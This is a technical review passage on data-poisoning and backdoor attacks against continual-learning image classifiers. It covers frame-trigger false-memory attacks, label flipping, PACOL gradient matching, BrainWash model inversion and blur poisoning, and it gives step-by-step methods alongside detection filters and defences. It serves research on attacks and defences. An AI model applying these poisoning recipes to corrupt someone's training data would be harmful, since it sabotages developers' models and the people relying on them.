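Continual Input-Aware Poisoning works only if the attacker can reach the target task's data while the model is learning that task. An attacker who arrives later has to insert corrupted samples into the data for later tasks. Researchers have tried this with mislabelled old images that have a faint trigger, mislabelled old images without one, and correctly labelled new images with slightly altered pixels. Generative replay ought to protect well against all three, because the learner sees clean examples of the target task again during every later update.

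### The false-memory attack

In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) tried to plant what they call a false memory of an old task in continual learning models, including replay learners.

1. The model learns task 1, the target task, from clean data.
2. The attacker takes some training images from task 1 and draws a frame around each digit, raising the pixels there from 0 (black) to 0.03 on a scale where 1 is white. A person can't see the difference.
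3. The attacker labels all these images "0", although none of them shows a 0.
4. The attacker adds them to the data of every later task, where they make up 1% of the total.
5. After training, the attacker adds the same frame to test images from task 1, and the classifier calls them 0s.

The attacker needs access to the data but not to the model's weights. Umer and Polikar used old images as the poison to directly counter the clean, correctly labeled old images that the replay generator keeps supplying.

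They tested two kinds of replay learner. One gives each replayed image a single label. The other uses distillation, which means it trains on all the probabilities the previous classifier assigned to the image. The table gives accuracy on task 1 under attack, averaged over ten runs. In the rows marked "shared", every task uses the same labels, so in Split MNIST a 0 and a 2 both count as the first class. In the rows marked "separate", the learner has to choose among the classes of all tasks so far.

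| Benchmark | Labels | Plain replay, no attack | Plain replay, attack | Distillation, no attack | Distillation, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation MNIST | shared | 96% | 12% | 97% | 11% |
| Split MNIST | shared | 96% | 45% | 99% | 45% |
| Rotation MNIST | separate | 73% | 9% | 80% | 9% |
| Split MNIST | separate | 84% | 42% | 95% | 43% |

Rotation MNIST has five tasks that show all ten digits, each task at a different angle. The figures near 10% and 45% are about the lowest possible on this test, because the attacker didn't put the frame on images of 0s. These make up about a tenth of the test images in Rotation MNIST and 46% of those in the first task of Split MNIST. The classifier got most of the 0s right and nearly everything else wrong. Accuracy on the other four tasks, which Umer and Polikar tested without the frame, changed by at most about three percentage points.

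A year later, *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) repeated the attack with poison in only the last of the five tasks. The results on MNIST hardly changed. The paper also tested the attack on two sets of colour photographs, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10, with a frame blended into the images at 1% strength. With plain replay, accuracy on task 1 fell from 63% to 14% on SVHN and from 81% to 40% on CIFAR-10. The models gave at least 98% of the framed images the label the attacker wanted, with or without distillation. A single poisoned update can therefore be enough, even when the model learned the target task several updates earlier.

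It is less clear whether the model has forgotten anything. In an ordinary backdoor, the classifier still recognises images that have no trigger, and Umer and Polikar expect theirs to mostly do the same. The classifier could then still perform the task, and the attacker would have to add the trigger to every image it is supposed to get wrong. Kang and colleagues object that attackers in continual learning usually can't do that. Umer and Polikar give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign with an invisible tag as a speed limit sign. But the frame in their experiments is a 3% change in the brightness of a digital image. To use it on a car, the attacker would probably need access to the image after the camera had taken it.

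The tests don't show whether the frame matters on the target task. The only task 1 images that Umer and Polikar tested without the frame were 0s, and "0" is also the label that the poison teaches. The classifier would get these images right whether it reacted to the frame or had simply learned to call every task 1 image a 0. Testing unframed 1s would distinguish these possibilities, but neither paper reports accuracy on unframed images from the other classes after the attack.

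### Label flipping without a trigger

Liu and Ditzler show what happens without the frame. They want the model to fail on ordinary test images from the target task. If $P$ is the poison that the attacker adds to the new data, the goal is

$$\max_P\; L\big(D_{\text{old}};\theta^*(P)\big),\qquad \theta^*(P)=\arg\min_\theta L\big(D_{\text{new}}\cup P;\theta\big).$$

The second expression describes the learner, which finds the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the poisoned new data. The first describes the attacker, who wants these weights to have the highest possible loss on the old task. Solving the problem exactly is impractical because the attacker would have to retrain the model to test each candidate poison.

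Label flipping avoids the calculation by using random images from the target task, which the attacker mislabels and adds to later tasks. The attacker swaps the labels if there are two classes and shifts each label by a random amount if there are ten. In offline training, the correctly labelled originals are in the same dataset and limit the effect of a few wrong labels. But in continual learning the originals are gone, so only the model's protection against forgetting limits that effect.

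These samples are easy to recognise if anyone inspects the data. In Split MNIST, a 0 in the last task would appear among 8s and 9s, so it would be in the wrong task as well as wrongly labelled. Liu and Ditzler therefore looked for new-task images with correct labels that would have the same effect.

### Matching the gradient of a false label

They call the resulting method PACOL, for "Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learners". It starts from a single step of gradient descent. Suppose that the learner has no protection against forgetting and trains on new data together with flipped old images. One step changes its weights from $\theta$ to

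$$\theta' = \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(D_{\text{new}};\theta)-\eta\,\underbrace{\nabla_\theta L\big(f(X_{\text{old}};\theta),Y_{\text{flip}}\big)}_{g_{\text{flip}}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $f$ is the network, and $X_{\text{old}}$ and $Y_{\text{flip}}$ are the old images and their false labels. The middle term teaches the new task. The last one, $g_{\text{flip}}$, does the damage.

Now replace the flipped images with altered images $X'$ from the new task, which keep their correct labels $Y_{\text{new}}$. The step becomes

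$$\theta' = \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(D_{\text{new}};\theta)-\eta\,\underbrace{\nabla_\theta L\big(f(X';\theta),Y_{\text{new}}\big)}_{g_{\text{poison}}(X')} .$$

Only the last term has changed. If $g_{\text{poison}}$ were equal to $g_{\text{flip}}$, the two steps would produce exactly the same weights, and the learner would forget just as much from correctly labelled images as from mislabelled ones. The attacker therefore solves

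$$\min_{X'}\ \operatorname{dist}\big(g_{\text{poison}}(X'),\,g_{\text{flip}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert X'-X_{\text{new}}\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The constraint prevents any pixel from changing by more than $\epsilon$, which was 16 on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale in the replay experiments. For the MNIST benchmarks, Liu and Ditzler measured the distance as the squared length of the difference between the two gradients. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they used negative cosine similarity, which compares only their directions.

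A very simple classifier shows how a correct label can do this. Suppose it outputs $p=\sigma(w\cdot x)$, the probability that image $x$ belongs to class 1, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. For an image with label $y$, the gradient of the usual loss is $(p-y)\,x$. If the classifier gives $p=0.95$ for an old image $x_o$ from class 1 and the attacker flips its label to 0, the gradient is $0.95\,x_o$. Subtracting this from $w$ lowers the probability of class 1 for images similar to $x_o$.

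The attacker can also add a faint copy of the old image, $0.1\,x_o$, to a new image $x_n$ that really belongs to class 0 and has $p=0.2$. If $p$ stays at about 0.2, the gradient is $0.2\,x_n+0.02\,x_o$. The label is correct, but the gradient includes $x_o$, so training on the altered image also makes the classifier less inclined to put $x_o$ in class 1. In a deep network, the attacker has to find the disturbance with an optimiser, and it needn't look like an old image.

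The example also suggests why PACOL should be weaker than flipping. The harmful part of the gradient is $0.02\,x_o$ instead of $0.95\,x_o$, almost fifty times smaller, because the disturbance has to be faint and a correctly labelled image that the classifier already recognises produces only a small gradient. The cosine version doesn't correct for this, because it can match the direction of $g_{\text{flip}}$ perfectly while the step is tiny.

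The weights also change during training, so a poison that matches the gradient at the start may not match it a thousand steps later. The attacker therefore simulates some of the training.

1. Compute $g_{\text{flip}}$ at the current weights of the attacker's model.
2. Adjust the pixels of the poisoned images in 40 small steps so that $g_{\text{poison}}$ moves towards $g_{\text{flip}}$, keeping every pixel within the limit.
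3. Train the attacker's model a little on the poisoned images.
4. Go back to the first step, for 15 rounds in the replay experiments.

The simulation contains no replay, although the learners in these experiments use it. PACOL therefore prepares its poison for a learner that forgets more easily than the real learners do.

### What the attacker has to know

Liu and Ditzler define three levels of knowledge.

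| Level | Victim's weights | Victim's architecture | Data from the target task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | known | known | the victim's own training data |
| Gray-box | unknown | known | other samples of the same kind |
| Black-box | unknown | unknown | other samples of the same kind |

Gray-box and black-box attackers train a surrogate on their own samples and use it to compute both gradients. At every level of access, the attacker can alter the new task's data but can't see the victim's replay generator. The attacker also needs images of the target task to compute $g_{\text{flip}}$. These are easy to get for handwritten digits but much harder for private medical scans. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement by reconstructing approximate old images from the victim's weights.

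An attacker who has only data similar to the victim's probably loses little by not having the victim's model. Liu and Ditzler conclude that white-box PACOL does the most damage, but against replay learners their figures support this clearly only on Rotation MNIST, where 5% poison left 83% accuracy on task 1 with the white-box attack and 87% with the black-box attack. On SVHN, the black-box attack did slightly more damage than the white-box attack at every poison ratio, although the differences are within the margin of error. The surrogate in that test belonged to a different family of networks from the victim.

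### How much the replay learners forgot

Each benchmark had five tasks. Liu and Ditzler targeted task 1 and added corrupted samples only to tasks 4 and 5. The table gives accuracy on clean test images from task 1 for a learner with generative replay.

| Benchmark | No poison | Flipped labels, 1% | Flipped labels, 3% | White-box PACOL, 1% | White-box PACOL, 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
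| Rotation MNIST | 93% | 50% | 22% | 87% | 85% |
| Split MNIST | 87% | 23% | 9% | 72% | 68% |
| Split SVHN | 71% | 36% | 20% | 69% | 65% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78% | 77% | 72% | 77% | 76% |

With 5% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell to 17% on Rotation MNIST, 4% on Split MNIST and 15% on SVHN. With white-box PACOL at 5%, accuracy was 83%, 66% and 60%, respectively. PACOL had a substantial effect on Split MNIST, a moderate effect on SVHN at the higher ratios and a barely visible effect on CIFAR-10. The two-point drop on SVHN at 1% was smaller than the margin of error.

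Neither attack did much harm to the task the model was learning at the time. On Split MNIST, accuracy on task 5 was 98% with or without poison. Flipping had a clear side effect only on Rotation MNIST, where accuracy on task 2 fell from 96% to 90% at a poison ratio of 1%. Tasks 1 and 2 show the same digits at different angles, so false labels for one could easily affect the other.

The very low accuracies for flipped labels on Split MNIST suggest that the classifier learned to swap the two labels in a task rather than forgetting the digits. Liu and Ditzler describe each task as a choice between two classes, so a classifier that had lost all knowledge of 0s and 1s would get about half of them right by guessing. One that gets 4% right can still tell them apart very well, and the developer could probably repair the task with a handful of correctly labelled images. This resembles the spurious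 forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found in language models.

Some of the fall in task 1 accuracy from 93% to 87% under PACOL on Rotation MNIST may have nothing to do with the poison. Accuracy on task 5 was 94.5% in the unpoisoned runs but about 97% in the PACOL runs, whichever version of the attack Liu and Ditzler used, and the difference is far outside the margin of error. With label flipping at 1%, it was 94.7%. It is hard to see why slightly altering 1% of the training images would improve a classifier this much, so the PACOL runs may have differed from the unpoisoned ones in some other way, for example by giving more weight to the current task. The further fall in task 1 accuracy to 83% as the poison ratio rises to 5% is better evidence that PACOL works, because it comes from comparing runs of the same attack.

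Label flipping, though crude, compares surprisingly well with Continual Input-Aware Poisoning. On Split MNIST, mislabelled old images at a ratio of 1% did about as much damage as Kang and colleagues' attack did with false labels on 25% of each task's data. The comparison is rough because the networks and training times differed. Kang and colleagues rejected plain label flipping because it ruined accuracy on the current task, but that happens when the attacker flips the current task's own labels, not when the attacker adds mislabelled images from an old task.

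### Why so little poison does so much

The size of this effect is puzzling, because the poison has so little weight in the learner's loss. Under the usual mixing rule, the new data have a weight of $1/\tau$ at task $\tau$, which is 0.2 at task 5. If 1% of them are mislabelled images from task 1, the poison has a weight of

$$0.2\times0.01=0.002 .$$

Replay has a weight of 0.8. If the four earlier tasks share this equally, clean replay of task 1 has a weight of $0.8/4=0.2$. The correct labels for task 1 then have 100 times the weight of the false ones.

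The result doesn't depend on when the attack takes place. If $p$ is the poison ratio, the weight of the poison relative to that of the target task's replay is

$$\frac{p\cdot\frac{1}{\tau}}{\left(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{\tau-1}}=p ,$$

because the longer sequence dilutes both equally.

Suppose the classifier can't distinguish the mislabelled images from the replayed ones. If there are a hundred correctly labelled images for every mislabelled one, its loss is lowest when it gives the correct label a probability of about 99%, and it should make hardly any more mistakes than before. This calculation already accounts for the larger gradient of a mislabelled image, since 99% is the point where a hundred small gradients balance one large one. Even at a poison ratio of 5%, the correct label would get about 95%. Rolnick and colleagues' classifiers worked despite far higher proportions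 of wrong labels. Yet accuracy on Rotation MNIST fell from 93% to 50% at a poison ratio of 1%.

Possibly the classifier *can* distinguish them, through the same real-versus-synthetic shortcut that may be at work in Continual Input-Aware Poisoning. Liu and Ditzler don't test this hypothesis. During the poisoned update, all the correctly labelled images of task 1 come from the generator, while all the mislabelled ones are real. The classifier can therefore fit both groups by giving generated images the correct labels and real images the false ones. Test images are real, so they get the false labels. If this is right, being real works as a trigger that the attacker doesn't have to add.

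Smith and colleagues' finding about real and synthetic images makes this plausible. The false-memory attack also shows that a classifier can learn to use a frame that changes brightness by 3%, and a generator probably leaves traces at least as clear. The traces may also accumulate. By task 5, the images of task 1 have passed through four generators in a row, and each of the last three learned from the previous one's images. *Generative Feature-driven Image Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) reports that samples became more and more corrupted over long sequences of tasks in earlier methods that trained each new generator to copy the old one's images.

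The hypothesis would also change how we interpret the false-memory attack. Umer and Polikar inserted real, mislabelled images from task 1 at the same ratio of 1%, and the frame hardly changed them. If the same images without a frame can make the classifier fail, their classifier may well have failed on ordinary images too.

The result on CIFAR-10 counts against the hypothesis. Photographs are harder to imitate than digits, so generated and real images should be easier to tell apart there, and flipped labels should do more damage, but at 1% they did almost none. Perhaps the classifier memorised the mislabelled photographs one by one instead of learning a rule from them, since there are only about 100 in a task of 10,000 images. But about 120 mislabelled digits per task were enough to do damage on Split MNIST, so the hypothesis would need to explain why photographs were easier to memorise.

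Repeated poisoning could add to the damage. In Shin and colleagues' replay loop, the old solver labels the replayed images. If the update on task 4 causes the solver to learn some false labels, it may assign them to the replayed images of task 1 at task 5. Those images have up to a hundred times the weight of the attacker's own samples, so a small error could become much larger. This doesn't explain how the first error arises, since the replay at task 4 is still clean.

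These explanations lead to different predictions. If the classifier is separating real images from generated ones, it should still do well on *generated* images of task 1 after the attack, and replacing the generated images with stored real ones, at the same weight, should make the attack almost harmless. If repeated poisoning is the main cause, poisoning only task 5 should do much less damage than poisoning tasks 4 and 5 together. Keeping even a small number of real samples would make a learner much safer under the first explanation than under the second.

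### The trade-off between damage and detection

Liu and Ditzler tested whether standard filters find the two kinds of poison. Each filter ranks the new images by how unusual they look and removes the most unusual ones, up to a budget set as a share of the dataset. In these tests 1% of the data were poisoned. With 10,000 images and a budget of 5%, the filter removes 500 images, and at least 400 of them are clean because only 100 are poisoned. Removing images at random would find about 5% of the poison, so a filter with a detection rate near 5% does no better than chance.

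The norm filter removes the images that are furthest from the average image of their class. The one-class SVM works like the filter that Kang and colleagues tried on replayed images. An isolation forest flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, and the local outlier factor flags points in sparse regions. All four methods can use raw pixels or features, which are the activations in the second-to-last layer of a network trained on task 1. The table gives the share of poisoned images found at a budget of 5%.

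| Filter | Flipped, Rotation MNIST | PACOL, Rotation MNIST | Flipped, CIFAR-10 | PACOL, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm, pixels | 98.5% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 3.9% |
| Norm, features | 96.4% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 4.5% |
| One-class SVM, features | 66.0% | 18.2% | 52.9% | 57.7% |
| Isolation forest, features | 81.7% | 6.8% | 59.4% | 2.6% |
| Local outlier factor, features | 29.8% | 7.6% | 16.5% | 2.9% |

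On handwritten digits, a 0 labeled "1" is far from the average 1, so the norm filter finds nearly all the images with flipped labels. It does little better than chance on PACOL's images, which are ordinary members of their class with faint changes. On photographs, the distance between two images in raw pixels is a poor guide to what they show, so the norm filter has to compare features instead to find even half of the images with flipped labels.

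The exception in the table is the one-class SVM on CIFAR-10, which found 57.7% of PACOL's images and 52.9% of the flipped ones. Even at a budget of 1%, it found about a third of PACOL's images. To change the gradient, PACOL has to change how the network processes an image, so a filter that examines the network's features could detect the attack. But the other filters examined the same features and missed it. A defender who didn't know which attack to expect would have no obvious reason to choose the one-class SVM.

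An attacker thus seems to face a choice between strong poison that is easy to find and weak poison that is hard to find, but the evidence for this comes from separate experiments. Liu and Ditzler ran the filters on small subsets (the 0s and 1s of Rotation MNIST and two tasks of CIFAR-10) and measured the damage on the full benchmarks. They report no accuracy for a learner trained on filtered data, so it is unclear whether the remaining poison could do any harm. If a filter removed 98% of the flipped images from a dataset with 1% poison, only about one image in 5,000 would still be poisoned. A developer who removes 5% of every update also loses mostly clean data, including rare examples that the model may need.

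The choice is also less stark on photographs, because neither attack did much damage on CIFAR-10 at the ratios for which detection figures exist. Flipping 1% of the labels had almost no effect. PACOL's images also had almost no effect, though they were hard to find with most filters.

The false-memory attack has an invisible trigger and a success rate close to 100%, but its samples still have false labels and come from the wrong task, like flipped ones. Umer and Polikar leave defences to future work. An invisible trigger can also be very easy for a program to find. The edges of an MNIST image are normally pure black, so a check for non-zero pixels there would detect the frame, and setting very dark pixels to zero would remove it.

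Filters like these judge each image separately. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) instead considers a defence that verifies tasks against one another, and analyses how often an attacker can strike. It calls an attack frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, and infrequent if that number stays fixed however long the sequence becomes. So the 2021 false-memory attack is frequent, because it poisons every task after the first, while the 2022 version and PACOL are infrequent. Under the paper's assumptions about noise, a learner with the defence still converges if the proportion of poisoned tasks shrinks towards zero. This long-run guarantee offers little protection to someone who uses the model straight after a poisoned update, which is when Umer and Polikar, and Liu and Ditzler, measured the damage from their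 attacks.

### Which forgetting attack came first

Kang and colleagues list among their contributions "the first poisoning attack that promotes catastrophic forgetting in continual learning". Their 2023 paper cites neither Umer and Polikar nor Ditzler's group, who had both published on the subject earlier.

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020), Umer, Dawson and Polikar had already made a continual learner fail on an earlier task by poisoning later ones. They used a visible trigger and a learner protected by elastic weight consolidation. Umer and Polikar extended the attack to generative replay in February 2021. These are backdoor attacks, which need a trigger at test time, whereas Kang and colleagues' attack makes the classifier fail on ordinary images. A model that fails only on altered images has not forgotten the task in the usual sense, even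 though Umer and Polikar call it forgetting.

*Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (Li and Ditzler, July 2022), the forerunner of PACOL, presented a clean-label attack that forces a network to forget a chosen earlier task. Accuracy on that task dropped significantly under three continual learning methods. The reply doesn't work against this paper, which described a poisoning attack that promotes catastrophic forgetting a year before the full paper by Kang and colleagues appeared. Kang and colleagues' claim to be first is therefore wrong as stated.

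Umer and Polikar, like Li and Ditzler, corrupt the tasks that come after the target, whereas Kang and colleagues corrupt the target task's own data and rely on the learner's generator to cause the damage later. None of the earlier attacks appears to have used the generator in this way.

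## Attacks on learners that keep no generator

A learner that relies on regularisation alone keeps only its weights from old tasks. It has no generator for an attacker to corrupt, but it also can't replay old examples to counteract the poison. Attacks on such learners show how much forgetting an attacker can cause just by overwriting the weights. This is a baseline for judging how much a replay generator adds to the risk.

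### Reconstructing old data from the weights

BrainWash, the attack by Abbasi and colleagues, aims to make a classifier forget every task before the current one. The victim has one shared network with a separate output layer for each task, and a penalty protects the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. The attacker has the victim's weights and the new task's data, but has no data from earlier tasks and doesn't know which form of penalty the victim uses. PACOL can work from a surrogate instead of the victim's weights, but it needs images of the target task.

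BrainWash replaces the missing images through *model inversion*, a search for inputs that a trained network assigns to a chosen class. For a class $y$ from an old task, the attacker solves

$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_{x}\; L(x,y;\theta_{\text{old}})+R_{\text{prior}}(x)+\alpha\,R_{\text{feat}}(x).$$

The first term makes the victim's network classify $x$ as $y$. Many meaningless patterns would do that, so the other terms push the result towards something like a photograph. $R_{\text{prior}}$ penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and large pixel values. Many networks have batch-normalisation layers, which store the average and variance of the network's activations during training, and $R_{\text{feat}}$ penalises reconstructed images that don't reproduce those statistics.

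The attacker then looks for noise $\delta$ to add to the new task's images, which keep their correct labels:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\hat{D}_{\text{old}};\theta^*(\delta))-\mu\,L(D_{\text{new}};\theta^*(\delta)),\qquad \theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_\theta L(D_{\text{new}}+\delta;\theta),$$

where no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. This has the same form as the problem behind PACOL, with reconstructed images in place of real ones and an added term for the new task. The *reckless* attacker sets $\mu$ to zero and ignores the new task, which is enough if the victim deploys the model without testing it. The *cautious* attacker expects a test and also tries to keep the loss on clean images of the new task low.

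Retraining the network for every candidate $\delta$ would take far too long, so the attacker simulates a single training step on the noisy images, calculates what change to the noise would make that step more harmful, applies that change and repeats. The simulation leaves out the victim's penalty.

Fully regularised reconstructions work about as well as real old images for computing the noise. On CIFAR-100, Abbasi and colleagues compared noise computed from each of these and from images reconstructed with the first term alone. Forgetting was between about 24 and 29 percentage points in all three cases, against 5 without poison. Deleting old data therefore does little to protect a developer who publishes the weights. Smith and colleagues' learner used the same kind of inversion to reduce forgetting, by replaying its old classes. If the victim had a replay generator, an attacker who obtained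 it could sample the old tasks from it without inversion.

### How much BrainWash makes a learner forget

In the main experiments, the attacker added noise to every image in the last task, a poison ratio of 100%. The table gives results for $\epsilon=0.3$, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first number in each cell is the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points. The number in brackets is accuracy on clean images from the new task, where guessing would get 10%. EWC is elastic weight consolidation, RWalk is another penalty method, and ANCL is a newer one that uses an auxiliary network.

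| Learner and benchmark | No poison | Random noise | Cautious | Reckless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 5.2 (68.3%) | 12.2 (57.5%) | 24.7 (42.2%) | 29.1 (25.5%) |
| EWC, miniImageNet | 3.9 (56.8%) | 14.6 (58.0%) | 27.9 (32.2%) | 34.4 (22.5%) |
| EWC, tinyImageNet | 0.4 (53.0%) | 7.3 (44.6%) | 28.4 (11.6%) | 25.9 (16.2%) |
| ANCL, CIFAR-100 | 0.1 (81.5%) | 3.6 (68.5%) | 6.2 (53.8%) | 30.4 (44.3%) |
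| RWalk, CIFAR-100 | 6.0 (70.1%) | 25.5 (48.8%) | 32.5 (47.0%) | 21.6 (53.5%) |

BrainWash clearly causes forgetting, but part of the effect comes from the amount of noise. With RWalk on CIFAR-100, random noise did more damage than the reckless attack. A change of 0.3 is about 77 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, where PACOL's limit was 16, and would probably be visible to anyone who looked at the images. At the smaller limit of 0.1, which is still above PACOL's, random noise did EWC no harm on CIFAR-100, while the cautious attack raised forgetting from 5.2 to 9.5 points and the reckless attack raised it to 12.6. This is better evidence that the optimisation works, though the damage is much smaller.

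Even the cautious attack lowered EWC's accuracy on the new task by 26 points on CIFAR-100. On tinyImageNet, it left EWC's accuracy close to chance, lower than after the reckless attack. A developer would notice the drop on a clean test set, but might not if the held-out test images came from the same poisoned source.

Abbasi and colleagues tried EWC with a range of penalty strengths, and higher values reduced forgetting only marginally while significantly harming the learner's overall performance. They also split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and attacked at different points in the sequence. The poison caused 17.5 points of forgetting at task 10 and 14.0 at task 20, compared with about 2 or less in unpoisoned runs. They attribute the decline in forgetting to the poisoned task being a smaller share of the sequence. That explanation is doubtful for a learner without replay, because it trains only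 on the poisoned task during the update, however many tasks came before. A penalty that has built up over more tasks could also explain the decline.

BrainWash damages all the earlier tasks together. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that targets one earlier task and is meant to spare the rest. The attacker needs access to the victim's model and the training data of every task. On five scrambled versions of MNIST, the attack lowered EWC's accuracy on the first task from 90% to 60%, while accuracy on each of the others stayed above 93%.

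### An attacker with access to one task

Both of these attackers need the victim's model. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has neither the model nor data from any other task. This attacker might be one of several companies that supply a developer with data. A single supplier could hardly corrupt most of a large dataset, but it might provide all the data for one small task.

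The attacker has nothing to optimise against, so they apply a standard image corruption, Gaussian blur in the main tests, and leave the labels correct. The attacker blurs either every class in the task or only half of them, which Pawlak and colleagues call the bait attack.

The main learner was Learning without Forgetting, which stores no old images. It trains the new network to reproduce the old network's answers on the new images, so it penalizes changes in the answers rather than in the weights. At test time, the learner must choose among the classes of all tasks. The table gives accuracy on clean images at the end of the sequence, averaged over five runs. For comparison, the last three rows show a learner trained on data from different tasks together.

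| Training | Blurred classes | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, in sequence | none | 50.2% | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10, in sequence | all | 39.9% | 59.1% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, in sequence | half | 41.9% | 43.8% | 50.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, in sequence | none | 47.3% | 23.0% | 65.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, in sequence | all | 23.3% | 12.5% | 58.6% |
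| Tiny ImageNet, in sequence | half | 33.9% | 17.5% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, together | none | 93.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, together | all | 0.1% | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, together | half | 46.2% | 93.8% | 92.7% |

In sequential training, blurring one task's data harmed both the model's memory of earlier tasks and its learning of later ones. On CIFAR-10, blurring one of a task's two classes lowered scores by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 points on later ones, even though the data for all those tasks were clean. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) mainly aimed to harm later learning, by poisoning one update so that the model fails to learn a later one. In their simplest attack, the model learns handwritten 2s under the label "9" before it has seen any real 9s.

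EWC had less accuracy to lose. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on earlier tasks was only 11.6% without any attack, barely better than guessing among ten classes, and blurring the whole task raised it to 15.0%. This makes the experiment a poor test of an attack meant to cause forgetting. EWC's accuracy also depends heavily on how it is tested. It did far better in the BrainWash experiments, where it only had to choose among the classes of one task.

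On CIFAR-100, blurring 80% of the images in the affected classes did much less damage than blurring all of them, and mild corruption did almost nothing. Using five kinds of corruption instead of one generally did less harm to the other tasks. The attacker therefore needs to corrupt nearly all of a class in the same way, strongly enough to be visible. However, blurry images with correct labels look like a quality problem rather than an attack, and a dirty lens could cause the same damage by accident.

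A developer may also miss the damage when testing the model. If the new task's validation images come from the same supplier, they are blurred too, and the model does reasonably well on them. Pawlak and colleagues found a large gap between accuracy on poisoned validation images and on clean test images, but a developer may have only the poisoned ones.

### How blur becomes a label

In joint training, the classifier learned from blurred images of two classes and sharp images of the other eight. It then almost never recognised sharp images of the two blurred classes (0.1% in the table). Blur was probably the easiest way to identify those classes, so the classifier assigned their sharp test images to the other eight.

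When every class in a task is blurred during sequential training, the learner can't use blur to tell the classes apart, so it still has to learn from the images' content. Blurring only half the classes restores this shortcut. After this attack on CIFAR-10, the model almost never predicted the blurred class and predicted the other class in the task far too often.

Generative replay creates a similar situation without an attacker, because the generator can leave traces that mark the old classes, as blur marked the poisoned ones. This real-versus-synthetic shortcut may explain much of the damage from Continual Input-Aware Poisoning. The link is only an analogy, since Pawlak and colleagues tested no learner with generative replay, but they showed that a mark on the training images alone can bring accuracy close to zero even when every label is correct.

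When learners stored 2,000 real images from CIFAR-10, blurring the third task did not harm the other tasks. Just after the attack, accuracy on earlier tasks was 93%, compared with 84.5% in the clean run, presumably because the classifier no longer confused sharp images with the blurred classes. Accuracy on the poisoned task fell to 0%.

Clean replay can therefore confine the damage to the poisoned task, and a good generator might do the same. However, the stored images were certain to be clean only because the attacker could corrupt only one task. An attacker can also weaken stored replay without poisoning any data. Amnesia (Sharshar et al.) does this by changing only which samples the learner replays.

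### Detecting a poisoned update

Pawlak and colleagues propose checking each update after training and undoing it if it looks poisoned. They base the check on task vectors. A task vector is normally the difference between a model's weights before and after it learns a task, but their algorithm compares the network's activations instead.

1. The developer saves the model before the update.
2. After the update, the developer runs the new task's images through both versions and averages the activations in each layer.
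3. The developer measures the difference between the two versions at each layer and adds these differences up from layer to layer. The total tends to climb faster for a poisoned task.
4. An angle expresses how steeply it climbs. The developer compares this with the angles from repeated training on an early task that is assumed to be clean.
5. If the new angle is too large, the developer restores the saved model and skips the task.

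With the threshold at the 90th percentile of the clean angles, the check caught 85% of the tasks with blur in every class and 70% of those with blur in half. It wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. The test was small. The paper describes a mix of 92% clean and 8% poisoned tasks, but the reported percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, so the false-alarm rate reflects one wrongly flagged task.

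Even if that rate is right, most alarms would be false when attacks are rare. If one update in 100 were poisoned, the check would catch it 70% to 85% of the time, but it would also flag about two of the 99 clean ones, so roughly three alarms in four would be false. The developer loses a legitimate update with each false alarm. An attacker who wanted to stop a model from learning something new could also trigger the alarm on purpose.

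The check also assumes that an unusually large change means poison. A clean task that differs a lot from the earlier ones could change the network just as much, and an attacker who knew about the check could try to keep the change small. The tests covered only image corruptions, which were not designed to avoid detection.

### A game between attacker and defender

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* asks which attacks a regularised learner can withstand in principle. After task $t$, the learner's weights are

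$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\left\{L_t(w)+\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w-w_{t-1}\rVert^2_{H_t}\right\},$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on the task's data and $H_t$ is a matrix that sets how strongly the learner resists each change to its previous weights. The penalty in elastic weight consolidation works in the same way, but here the defender can choose a new $H_t$ for each task.

The attacker adds a disturbance $\delta_t$ to the data. The two sides play the game

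$$\min_{H_t}\max_{\delta_t}\; R_t(w_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2\le M ,$$

in which $M$ is the attacker's budget for one task. $R_t$ is the *excess risk*, the model's total expected loss over all tasks so far minus the lowest total that any single model could achieve. The game is zero-sum, because whatever excess risk the attacker adds is the defender's loss.

The theory covers the size and direction of the attacks as well as their frequency. A budget is unbounded if it grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks $T$. An attack is *shifted* if it pushes the data consistently in one direction, and *non-shifted* if the disturbances average to zero.

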